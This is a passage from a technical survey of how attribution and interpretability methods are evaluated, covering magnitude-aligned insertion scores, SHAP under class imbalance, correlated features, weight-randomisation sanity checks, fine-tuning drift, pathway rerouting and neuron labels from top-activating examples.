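Here $A_i$ is the attribution of the $i$-th pixel or group of pixels, and $N$ is the number of steps. If the attributions are proportional to the effects, the two curves coincide. The penalty at each step is the distance between them, $|MR_k - DR_k|$. The insertion score is the average response minus the average penalty. The deletion score adds the average penalty to the average response, because a lower score is better in that test.

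Suppose an image has three regions with attributions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and restoring them one by one raises the response to 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0. The density response, which is the cumulative share of attribution, is identical, so there is no penalty and the score is the average response, 0.83. Adding 0.5 to each attribution keeps the order the same, and an ordinary insertion test still gives 0.83, but the density response becomes 0.44, 0.76 and 1.0. The gap between the two responses averages 0.10, and this penalty lowers the score to 0.73.

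In an example from Walker and colleagues, two attribution methods highlight the same warplane, but one map has a lot of scattered noise around the plane. The noisy map scores higher on the ordinary insertion test, 0.992 to 0.975. The new score subtracts a penalty of 0.183 for the noisy map and 0.067 for the cleaner one, which puts the cleaner map ahead, 0.908 to 0.809. Walker and colleagues regard this as the correct result, although a sharp picture is weak evidence that a map describes the model accurately.

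The new score also relies on the assumption that effects add up in proportion to attributions, which fails when parts of the image are redundant. If either of two regions is enough for the model to recognise the plane, restoring one raises the response to 1. An attribution that splits the credit equally has a density response of only 0.5 at that point, so it is penalised. An attribution that gives all the credit to one region avoids the penalty, although the model would respond just as strongly to the other region. Walker and colleagues suggest subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to balance the biases of the two tests.

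Multiplying every attribution by the same number leaves the score unchanged, because the density response is a share. The authors want this property because they care about the ratios between attribution scores. This also means the score cannot show that effects have kept their absolute size.

### Measures that pick different winners

Datasets often contain far more examples of one class than another, such as many repaid loans and few defaults. Researchers treat this imbalance by reweighting or resampling the data, and want to know which treatment distorts the explanations least. In the simulation study *How Class Imbalance Treatments Distort SHAP Attribution Fidelity*, Kara (2026) ranked six treatments by each of eleven measures of error in SHAP scores, then calculated Kendall's tau between the rankings.

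The measures of order and top-k membership mostly agreed on which treatments were better. Any two of them had a tau of at least 0.47, so they ordered at least 11 of the 15 pairs of treatments the same way. The L1 error, which adds up absolute differences, and the L2 error, which is Euclidean distance, agreed perfectly with each other. But their tau with the order and top-k measures ranged from $-0.20$ to 0.33. L1 and Spearman's rho, for instance, ordered only 8 of the 15 pairs the same way, about as many as expected by chance.

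Cosine similarity uses the scores themselves, yet its results agreed with those of the rank measures, and its tau with L1 was $-0.20$. This may be because the treatments differ largely in how much they scale all the SHAP scores up or down together, and cosine similarity ignores overall scale.

With only six treatments, the agreement among the rank measures is less impressive than it looks, because two random orderings of six items have a tau of 0.47 or more about 14 percent of the time. Kara's comparison is also ordinal, so some of the disagreements may involve treatments with almost equal errors. The split between the two groups is still a good reason to report at least one measure from each.

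The order and size of attribution scores can both stay about the same even when the model's output changes. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) examines SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rarer class by interpolating between real ones. On a credit dataset with 48 features, the importance rankings with and without SMOTE had a Spearman correlation of 0.96, and the top features kept roughly the same scores. The paper concludes that SMOTE largely preserved what the model had learned about the features but distorted its probabilities. SHAP scores can hide such a distortion because they add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. If resampling raised every predicted probability by 0.2, the average would also rise by 0.2, and all the scores would stay the same. But a lender who rejects applicants above a fixed probability of default would reject many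 more of them.

### Correlated inputs

Conversely, a ranking can change even when a model's predictions barely do. The simplest cause is a near-tie between scores, and another is correlated inputs. Suppose one model predicts cancer from the perimeter of cell nuclei and another from their area. Perimeter and area rise and fall together, so the models give nearly the same prediction for every real patient. But their attribution scores are completely different in both order and size, so comparing the sizes of the scores instead of their order wouldn't help.

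Whether the two models use the same mechanism depends on which interventions matter. Changing the perimeter while holding the area fixed affects only the first model. The changed ranking is therefore important to someone who wants to know how the model would respond to a faulty perimeter measurement, but not to someone who only needs the same predictions for ordinary patients.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, formalize this situation as a theorem. Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$. It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce, and complete if it orders every pair of features without ties. The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, meaning that for any two features in a correlated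 group, one model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. Under this assumption, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

The proof uses two such features and two models that score them in opposite orders. A complete ranking has to put one feature first, and a stable ranking has to keep the same feature first for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable contradicts one model's scores. The proof was also checked by computer. The conclusion follows almost immediately from the premise, so its importance in practice depends on how often the premise holds.

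Correlation alone doesn't guarantee it. The authors' argument for the premise also requires the features to be interchangeable, so that swapping them leaves the expected error unchanged, and training to involve some randomness. Their experiments show that both conditions matter. They trained 50 tree-based models on a breast cancer dataset and counted how often two models ordered a pair of features differently:

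- "Worst perimeter" and "worst area", with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, swapped places in 48 percent of comparisons, close to the maximum of 50.
- "Mean area" and "mean concave points", with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in only 2 percent.

In data from the company Lending Club, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much. None of the correlated pairs was unstable. Without random sampling of rows and columns during training, all 50 models produced identical rankings. The claim in the paper's subtitle that no ranking can have all three properties "under collinearity" is therefore too broad.

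Unstable rankings of correlated features are still common. In 52 of 77 public datasets, at least one correlated pair swapped places in more than 10 percent of comparisons. But part of the instability in the breast cancer experiment came from changing the test data along with the model. Keeping the test set fixed reduced the number of unstable pairs from 162 to 102 out of 435.

Some of these swaps involve large changes in the scores. In boosted trees, each tree corrects the errors of the previous ones, so when features are correlated, the one that the first tree happens to use can receive credit that the others might have had. For a correlation of 0.9, a simple theory predicts that the trees will use the first feature 5.3 times as often as the others. Measured ratios ranged from 1.3 to 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees.

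Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over many retrained models and reporting features as tied when the data can't separate them. On the breast cancer data, it took many models to reduce the swap rate for perimeter and area. The rate was 45 percent for both single models and averages of ten, and 30 percent for averages of 25. It was zero for averages of 50, but they had only 50 models, so if they drew without replacement, there was no second average to compare with the first. They also acknowledge that averaged scores describe what training tends to produce rather than what one particular model does, which a company that has deployed that model may need to know.

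A simpler check is to compare a few models of similar accuracy. *Machine learning based multimodel prediction of poor wellbeing, generalized anxiety disorder* does this with Spearman correlations between the SHAP rankings of three tree-based models. As with any rank correlation, the result doesn't distinguish swaps between features of nearly equal importance from large shifts in importance.

### Neighbouring pixels

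Neighbouring pixels are often strongly correlated, but top-k overlap treats a shift of one pixel as a complete miss. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in attacks that imperceptibly alter an image to change its attribution map. It found that, under the usual measures, random noise could look as damaging as a deliberate attack.

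Their measures count near misses as hits. Let $S_k$ be the set of top-$k$ pixels before the attack and $T_k$ the set afterwards. $N_w(S_k)$ contains every pixel within $w$ rows and $w$ columns of a pixel in $S_k$, so $w = 1$ gives a 3 by 3 window around each. The new overlaps are

$$\frac{|N_w(S_k) \cap T_k|}{k} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{|S_k \cap N_w(T_k)|}{k}$$

The overlap between two top-k sets is measured twice, because widening the first set can give a different result from widening the second. In one photograph of a flower, the two top-1,000 sets shared 14 percent of their pixels. With a 5 by 5 window, the overlap was 40 or 62 percent, depending on which set was widened. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a 3 by 3 window raised one of the overlaps from about 40 percent to above 90. For rank correlations, Kamath and colleagues average each pixel's attribution with those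 of its neighbours before ranking.

Wider windows can never lower these scores, and they raise the agreement expected by chance. The MNIST comparison uses the top 100 of an image's 784 pixels. Two random sets of 100 pixels would overlap by about 13 percent without a window, but by nearly 70 percent with a 3 by 3 window. The 90 percent figure is therefore hard to interpret without a chance baseline. The method also needs a notion of neighbourhood, which words and attention heads don't have in the same sense. For tabular data, Caraker and colleagues similarly suggest reporting the total importance of a correlated group and leaving its members unranked.

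### A size measure that rewards a scrambled explanation

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, test explanations by trying to rebuild the model from them. For each feature $j$ they draw a curve $c_j$ that gives the feature's contribution at each of its values. With SHAP, for example, they sort people by income into bins and average the SHAP scores for income in each bin. They then add up the curves,

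$$g(x) = \alpha_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{p} c_j(x_j)$$

and measure how well $g$ reproduces the model's predictions on new data, using $R^2$. A perfect copy scores 1, and always predicting the model's average output scores 0. The only fitted number is the constant $\alpha_0$, so the sizes of the contributions have to be right as well as their order. The sum cannot represent interactions between features, which limits how well any explanation can score.

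On 13 real datasets, SHAP averaged 0.798 and LIME averaged 0.540. When Selbæk and Hammer allowed each curve to be rescaled, SHAP rose only to 0.823, but LIME rose to 0.762. Much of LIME's deficit therefore came from scale, because its fitting procedure shrinks the coefficients and makes its contributions too small.

They then damaged the explanations to test which quality measures would detect it. In some versions they added random noise to each curve, with a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2 times the curve's amplitude. In another they shuffled the values along each curve, so that the contribution of a high income might be assigned to people with a low one. The table gives the proportion of cases in which each measure rated the intact explanation above the damaged one; guessing would give 0.5.

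| Measure | Noise 0.5 | Noise 2 | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.940 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| $R^2$ of the rebuilt model | 0.932 | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.962 | 0.347 |
| Sparseness | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.291 |

Infidelity is a size measure. It changes the input slightly at random, uses the attributions to predict the change in output, and averages the squared error. It detected heavy noise well but gave the shuffled explanation the better score in about two thirds of cases. The shuffled SHAP curves had an $R^2$ of $-0.416$, which is worse than no explanation. Selbæk and Hammer point out that shuffling preserves the magnitudes of the attributions, and think infidelity mostly tests magnitude. That would explain a result near 0.5, but not 0.347.

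A global importance ranking would probably not reveal the damage either. Each bin holds about the same number of people, so shuffling leaves a feature's mean absolute score roughly unchanged. The features could keep the same order and similar mean absolute scores even though the contributions were assigned to the wrong people.

Sparseness did worse than chance throughout, because it measures how concentrated the attributions are, and noise tends to concentrate them. The best performer, faithfulness correlation, replaces random groups of features with their averages and correlates the resulting changes in output with the groups' total attributions. Because it is a correlation, it is unaffected by the overall scale of the attributions. The experiment didn't test this weakness, because none of the damaged versions only shrank all the curves together, even though something close to such shrinkage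 affects LIME's scores.

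## Input attributions when the model itself is changed

If attributions describe how a model computes its answers, they should change when the computation does. A drastic way to check is to replace a network's learned weights with random numbers and compare the attributions before and after. Some attributions barely change, and others appear changed or unchanged depending on whether the comparison keeps their signs.

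### Randomising the weights

The best-known version of this test comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map is an attribution for an image, with one score per pixel. For photographs, Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet. They randomised its weights in 17 stages, starting nearest the output and working down to the input. At each stage they compared the new map with the original, using Spearman's rho on the signed scores, Spearman's rho on the absolute values, and two measures of visual similarity. They also tested smaller networks that classify digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion MNIST).

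Most of the attribution methods start from the gradient, which is how fast the score $S$ for a class changes as each pixel changes:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}, \qquad E_{\text{grad}\times\text{input}}(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying each pixel's gradient by that pixel's value. Integrated gradients does something similar with its averaged gradient. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero each time it passes back through a ReLU, a unit that outputs zero when its input is negative. Grad-CAM uses gradients to combine the activations of a late layer into a coarse heat map.

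The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially as the randomisation went on, but the Guided Backpropagation maps barely changed on any network. In one example, a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays produced virtually the same Guided Backpropagation map with completely random weights as with its trained ones.

For integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high, and the outline of a bird in one photograph was still visible after several stages of randomization. But the rank correlation of the signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers became random. In a separate calibration, comparisons with maps of pure noise gave correlations within 0.002 of zero, so when signs were kept, the new maps correlated with the originals about as little as noise would.

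Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the training labels on the two smaller datasets and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Their gradient and Grad-CAM maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the real labels. Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. With the other two methods, many scores changed sign but the digit remained easy to recognise. The researchers thought an analyst could mistake such maps for legitimate ones.

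### Why the order of absolute values survives

A linear model with two inputs, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, is enough to reproduce the effect. Its gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$. Gradient-times-input gives $(w_1x_1, w_2x_2)$, and so does integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. Take the input (10, 1) and two unrelated sets of weights:

| Weights | Output | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
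| (0.5, −0.8) | 4.2 | (0.5, −0.8) | (5.0, −0.8) |
| (−0.7, 0.6) | −6.4 | (−0.7, 0.6) | (−7.0, 0.6) |

Gradient-times-input ranks the first input first by absolute value in both models, although the output changes sign between them. If the values are ranked with their signs, the order reverses. The plain gradient ranking changes even when signs are ignored, because the second input's gradient has the larger absolute value in the first model and the smaller one in the second.

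Other random weights would usually give the same result. If both weights come independently from a normal distribution centred on zero, the first input has the larger absolute product with probability

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan 10 \approx 0.94$$

Two models drawn this way agree on the absolute order 88 percent of the time, but on the signed order only 50 percent of the time. The absolute ranking mostly reflects the input, where 10 is larger than 1.

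Images with an empty background are an extreme case. Suppose 150 of a digit's 784 pixels are non-zero. Gradient-times-input is exactly zero for the other 634 in any network, so they tie for last place by absolute value. Even if two networks order the 150 non-zero pixels at random, Spearman's rho for the absolute values is about 0.985. If the signs are also random, the expected rho for the signed values is zero. Inactive latents inflated Kendall's tau in the same way in the earlier example, but here the usual correction for ties doesn't help, because the zeros do rank below all the other pixels.

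Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested this explanation by removing the multiplication by the input from integrated gradients. On Inception, the visual similarity between the original and randomised maps fell to a little over half its previous level. But with BERT, a language model they had trained to classify sentences from film reviews, the attributions became dissimilar after randomisation whether or not they kept the multiplication. Each word's attribution is a sum over the hundreds of numbers that represent the word in the model. Positive and negative terms tend to cancel, so the total retains little of the input's own pattern.

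### Objections to the test

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a conflict between two tests of attribution methods. Guided Backpropagation does badly on the test that randomises the model's weights, but it beat the gradient, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients on a test that blurs the 30 highest-scoring regions of an image and measures how far the model's confidence falls.

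Part of their explanation is that noisy maps score well on the randomisation test. A map of pure noise would get a near-perfect score because it never resembles the original. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may be part of why the plain gradient passes.

They also point out that randomising from the top down leaves much of the network intact. If the trained lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the random layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should give the grass a low score throughout. Strongly active features also tend to stay influential under random weights. Binder and colleagues prove a bound for a single neuron that works like the linear example. If it has equally many large and small inputs, and every large one is at least ten times any small one, the small inputs together outweigh a positive total from the large ones at most about 3 percent of the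 time.

Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores. The attribution map also changed little, as it should have. Binder and colleagues still accept that changing a model's parameters should change its explanations. They think the test can show whether a map responds to randomisation at all, but cannot be used to rank the methods whose maps do respond. They also recommend comparing signed attribution scores.

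Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a map that highlights the digit could be correct for both a trained network and a random one. They built tasks in which the correct maps should differ. In one, the network had to recognise whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation maps for the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while those for a random network highlighted both objects. The comparison was visual and used selected examples, but it shows that these maps can depend on what a network has learned.

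These objections matter when choosing an attribution method, but they do little to support the inference that a model is unchanged because its map is. The input's own pattern, the surviving lower layers and the simplicity of the task can all lead two very different networks to produce similar maps. ResNet-34 is an exception, because its outputs also stayed similar. In the last stage of the original test, no trained layers were left, yet the Guided Backpropagation maps for ordinary photographs still looked the same.

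A randomised copy of the model is therefore a useful baseline. Suppose the film company finds a rank correlation of 0.95 between the attributions of its old and new classifiers. If the correlation between the old classifier and a randomised copy is 0.90, most of that agreement doesn't depend on what either classifier learned. A correlation of zero with the randomised copy would make the 0.95 much more informative. Researchers have since applied the same kind of control to sparse autoencoders by training them on transformers with random weights.

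### Drift during fine-tuning

Companies don't deploy networks with random weights, but they do fine-tune networks, which means training them further on a particular task. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, followed the attributions of two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, over five passes through the training data, called epochs. The tasks were to classify sentences from film reviews and to judge whether a sentence answers a question. After each epoch, Dhayalkar computed gradient-times-input for every word in 500 fixed examples, took absolute values and rescaled them to add up to 1. The drift at epoch $t$ is

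$$D_t = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P}\left[1 - \rho\big(\tilde{E}_t(x), \tilde{E}_{t-1}(x)\big)\right]$$

where $P$ is the set of examples, $\tilde{E}_t(x)$ the rescaled attributions and $\rho$ Spearman's rank correlation. Drift is zero if no words change places.

The paper defines a "reasoning stabilization point" as the first epoch at which the average of two consecutive drift values is no higher than the median drift for the whole run. The stabilization point was epoch 3 in every run. Accuracy rose by at most 1 percentage point afterwards, and Dhayalkar concludes that the evidence behind the predictions stabilizes early.

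The definition makes this result almost inevitable. Five epochs give four drift values, and if these fall steadily, their median is the average of the second and third. Drifts of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would also "stabilise" at epoch 3, although the rankings would still be changing drastically. The actual drift values, which the paper plots, are better evidence than the stabilisation point, and a comparison with a randomised model would help interpret them. The BERT result from Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggests that word attributions respond to the weights, but it used signed scores, and Dhayalkar discards the signs.

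In a second experiment, Dhayalkar gave the models a shortcut by adding an artificial marker word, matched to the correct label, to about 80 percent of the training examples. The validation examples had no marker. Stabilisation again came at epoch 3 in every run, so this summary of the rank changes was the same with and without the shortcut. The marker's share of the total attribution, which is a size measure, rose to a peak at around the same time. If a marker already ranks first and its share grows from 30 to 70 percent while the other words keep their order, the drift is zero.

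Validation accuracy at epoch 3 was 1.7 to 4.6 points lower than without the markers. But it was still between 84 and 90 percent, so a team without a marker-free run for comparison might not have suspected anything. Measuring the marker's share also required knowing which word to look for, and real shortcuts are rarely so easy to identify. Fine-tuning can change a model's internal circuits too, and scores for input words don't measure those changes.

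### Chest X-rays before and after fine-tuning

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *When Fine-Tuning Changes the Evidence*, compared three image networks that sort chest X-rays into five classes, including pneumonia, tuberculosis and COVID-19. They first trained only the final layers, on top of a network pretrained on ImageNet, and then fine-tuned the earlier layers too. They found that the attribution maps stayed centred on roughly the same parts of the chest, but the highlighted areas changed by an amount that depended on the network.

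A later paper by the same authors, *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (2026), gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment. It uses only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly before and after fine-tuning, so a changed map doesn't simply reflect a corrected mistake.

The maps came from two variants of Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ gives each of a layer's feature maps one weight, whereas LayerCAM weights every location separately. Elangovan and Ting rescaled each map from 0 to 1 and marked every pixel above 0.2. For the maps before and after fine-tuning, the table gives the Jaccard overlap of the marked areas, the Pearson correlation of the full maps, and the shift, which is how far the map's centre of mass moved as a fraction of the image's diagonal.

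| Method | Network | Overlap | Pearson | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 | 0.090 |
| LayerCAM | DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 | 0.096 |
| LayerCAM | ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 | 0.101 |
| Grad-CAM++ | DenseNet201 | 0.690 | 0.345 | 0.100 |
| Grad-CAM++ | InceptionV3 | 0.643 | 0.386 | 0.136 |
| Grad-CAM++ | ResNet50V2 | 0.383 | 0.506 | 0.138 |

Elangovan and Ting treat overlap as the main measure. InceptionV3 looks the most stable under LayerCAM and DenseNet201 under Grad-CAM++, so they argue that nobody should call a model's explanations stable without naming the attribution method. The choice of method made a particularly large difference for InceptionV3 on COVID-19 images, where overlap was 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++.

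Under both methods, their data show that Pearson correlation ranks the three networks in the opposite order to overlap. ResNet50V2, which they describe as failing under both methods, is the most stable of the three by Pearson correlation. The data therefore support a further conclusion, which they don't draw, that anyone who calls an explanation stable should also name the measure of agreement.

One possible reason for the conflict is the low cut-off of 0.2. If a map covers 80 percent of an image both times, two randomly placed areas of that size would overlap by 0.67. The overlap could therefore stay high even if the values inside the area were rearranged, which would fit InceptionV3's 0.777 and 0.220. If so, the size measure detected a change in InceptionV3 that the membership measure largely missed. For ResNet50V2, the membership measure shows the larger change.

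None of these measures can establish how far the networks' computation changed. Elangovan and Ting interpret the new maps as a reorganisation of internal representations, but they didn't intervene on those representations. Fine-tuning also raised the networks' AUC, a measure of how well they separate the classes, from about 0.97 to above 0.99, so their computation certainly changed, but the maps don't show which parts.

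### The same output by a different route

People can build a model to show a chosen explanation, but an attribution can also mislead when nobody designed the network to do so and its weights stay fixed. This happens because masking part of the input can make the network reach the same output in a different way, which *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) calls pathway rerouting.

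The insertion test restores an image's pixels in order of attribution. Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO) searches directly for the pixel order that scores best on this test. On two ImageNet classifiers, it outscored the best standard method. Its insertion score was 0.729 on VGG16, compared with 0.487 for the best standard method, and 0.849 on ResNet50, compared with 0.566.

Zhang and McMillan then checked whether the masked images used the same internal features as the original. Image networks organise their activations into channels, each of which looks for one pattern across the whole image. For each intact image, they set channels in a late layer to zero one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowered the model's confidence most, until confidence had fallen by half. They repeated the insertion test without those channels and calculated the share of the score that remained.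 They also compared the late-layer activations for the masked images with those for the intact image. The results for VGG16 include a constrained version of EQO, described below:

| Method | Insertion score | Share kept without the channels | Mean squared difference | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQO | 0.729 | 0.793 | 3.619 | 0.344 |
| Constrained EQO | 0.512 | 0.360 | 0.545 | 0.688 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.477 | 0.358 | 0.573 | 0.640 |
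| Integrated gradients | 0.098 | 0.357 | 1.173 | 0.260 |

The standard methods kept well under half of their scores, which is plausible because the same removal halves the model's confidence in the intact image. EQO kept 79 percent, so most of its score didn't depend on the channels behind the original prediction. On ResNet50 it kept 82 percent, compared with 38 to 46 percent for the other methods in the main comparison. Removing the same number of random channels from VGG16 left every method's score almost unchanged.

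The size of the activation differences separates EQO from the other methods much better than their direction does. Integrated gradients produces activations with a lower cosine similarity to the originals than EQO does. But integrated gradients has an insertion score of only 0.098, so its masked images mostly fail to recover the prediction, and we would expect their activations to differ. EQO recovers the prediction even though the mean squared difference between its activations and the originals is three times as large.

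EQO can itself create patterns that lead the network to predict a class. Zhang and McMillan started from a completely black image and used EQO to target each of 999 classes in turn, and VGG16 predicted the target class 94.7 percent of the time. The constrained version of EQO blocks any search step that would push an activation further from its value on the original image. This reduced the success rate on black images to 0.1 percent, while the insertion score stayed slightly above that of the best standard method.

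Considering the sizes of the attributions as well as their order wouldn't have revealed the rerouting. The magnitude-aligned score from Walker and colleagues, for example, compares attributions with the model's output, and here the model produced the output that the test rewarded. Detecting the rerouting required measuring or removing something inside the network.

The internal tests also have weaknesses. Any masking changes the activations somewhat, and no threshold separates a harmless change from rerouting. Setting channels to zero can also put a network into a state it would never reach on a real image. On DeiT-Small, an image transformer, Zhang and McMillan removed patches of the image instead of channels, and the test no longer singled out EQO. EQO kept 45 percent of its score, while two established methods kept 46 and 47 percent. The black-image test still separated the two versions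 of EQO, with success rates of 99.5 percent without the constraint and 0.1 percent with it.

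## What the strongest-activating examples say about a neuron

Researchers often label a neuron using only the examples that activate it most. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes two automatic methods that do this for image networks. MILAN uses a neuron's top 15 images, and CLIP-Dissect uses its top 100. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published labels for about 300,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. They showed GPT-4 the five text excerpts that activated a neuron most and asked what the excerpts had in common.

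A list of a neuron's strongest-activating examples ranks inputs instead of components. It shows only the highest part of the neuron's response curve, which gives its activation on every possible input. Activations below the cut-off can change without affecting the list, as long as they stay below it.

### Two response curves with the same top ten

Imagine a neuron in the film company's classifier that adds 0.1 to a review's score for each unit of activation. The company runs the same 10,000 reviews through the old model and the retrained one:

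| Reviews | Number | Activation before | Activation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten most enthusiastic | 10 | 9.1 to 10.0 | 9.1 to 10.0 |
| Other favourable reviews | 4,990 | 3 | 0 |
| Unfavourable reviews that mention a sequel | 1,000 | 0 | 3 |
| Other unfavourable reviews | 4,000 | 0 | 0 |

Anyone who reads the top ten examples will label the neuron "praise" both before and after retraining. The label fits every review that activates the neuron before retraining, but only 10 out of 1,010 afterwards, when the neuron also adds 0.3 to the score of a thousand unfavourable reviews. Printing the activation values next to the examples wouldn't reveal the change, because the top ten values are the same in both models.

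Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this point in *Don't trust your eyes*, a study of feature visualization, in which software synthesises the image that activates a unit most. Suppose a researcher knows exactly which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activation, and what those two values are. If the researcher predicts the midpoint of those values for every new input, the error is never more than half the range. They prove that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error, because for every rule there is a function with the same two extremes on which the rule is wrong by at least half the range. They also prove that no rule is guaranteed to identify whether a new activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

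This holds for neural networks in general and for much simpler functions. Take two linear functions of two inputs that each lie between 0 and 1:

$$f(x) = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2, \qquad g(x) = 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$$

The linear functions $f$ and $g$ both reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), but at (1, 0), $f$ is 0.9 and $g$ is 0.1. The extremes determine a linear function only if it has a single input.

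The theorem concerns guarantees, so it allows for the worst possible function. Trained neurons may be easier to interpret than that, and Geirhos and colleagues note that it helps if a function can change only slowly from one input to the next. Ten real examples also provide more information than one maximum, although all ten come from the top of the neuron's activation range. Experiments are needed to measure how far top examples mislead in practice.

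### One neuron, several convincing labels

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, examined the same neurons with four collections of text: questions from Quora, two sets of sentences from Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. They ran all 624,712 sentences through BERT without training it further. For each neuron they studied, they looked at the ten sentences in a collection that activated it most strongly.

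The top Quora sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences began with a date and described a past event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the novels, they described characters pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each list suggests a clear label, but the three labels are unrelated.

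To find out how common this was, two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained top sentences or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from neurons, but in only 4 of the 29 random sets. The patterns were therefore mostly real, but neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each across the four collections. Randomly chosen directions in BERT's activations looked just as meaningful as neurons, with patterns in 27 of 33 sets.

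Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by the geometry of BERT's activations. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each collection occupies its own region, so a simple classifier can tell which collection most sentences came from. The sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close together, so they often share a topic whether or not the direction represents it. Annotators also differed in how many patterns they saw, from 0.56 per set for one to 1.6 for another.

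The researchers also looked beyond the top ten. They divided each collection into five equal groups by activation and counted how often each of 915 common words appeared in each group. Within a single collection, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23 to 30 percent of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. Only 1.9 percent of pairs did so in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce, so some directions in BERT have a stable meaning, but a pattern in one collection is weak evidence that a given neuron does.

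The annotated sample was small. The finding that random directions look as meaningful as neurons also may not apply to ordinary neurons, because "neuron" here means one coordinate of the vector that BERT's final layer produces for a sentence. Such a coordinate is part of the residual stream and, unlike the neurons described earlier, doesn't have its own input weights. In the last layer of an image transformer, Oikarinen and Weng's short descriptions predicted the activations of residual-stream coordinates with an average correlation of 0.15, compared with 0.35 for ordinary neurons.

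The dataset effect matters for any comparison between models. If the film company takes the old model's top examples from old reviews and the new model's from new reviews, a neuron's label can change even if the neuron hasn't. The company needs to run the same reviews through both models, and even then, a label that stays the same applies only to reviews of that kind.

### How much of a neuron's effect the top examples account for

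A label based on the top examples would still be useful if those examples accounted for most of what the neuron does. Oikarinen and Weng measured this in ResNet-50, an image classifier, by setting each channel to zero in turn. (They treat each channel as a neuron.) The impact of neuron $k$ on image $x$ is

$$I_k(x) = \frac{\Delta\text{Acc}_k(x) - \Delta L_k(x)}{2}$$

The first term is the neuron's effect on whether the network classifies the image correctly, as a share of all correct answers. The second is its effect on the loss, the error that training minimises, as a share of the total loss. A positive impact means that the neuron helps. Top Impact is the share of the neuron's total impact that comes from the fraction $\beta$ of images with the highest activations:

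$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta N} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}$$

Here $x_{(1)}$ is the image that activates the neuron most, $x_{(2)}$ the next, and so on through all $N$ images. If every image mattered equally, Top Impact would equal $\beta$. These are the averages for the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set:

| Top images | Share of all images | First layer | Last block | All neurons |
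|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.054% | 0.319% | 0.258% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.319% | 2.007% | 1.522% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The 15 images that MILAN uses account for about 0.25 percent of a neuron's effect. Even the top 10 percent of images account for less than a third on average, and for 39 percent in the last block, where neurons respond to the most complex patterns.

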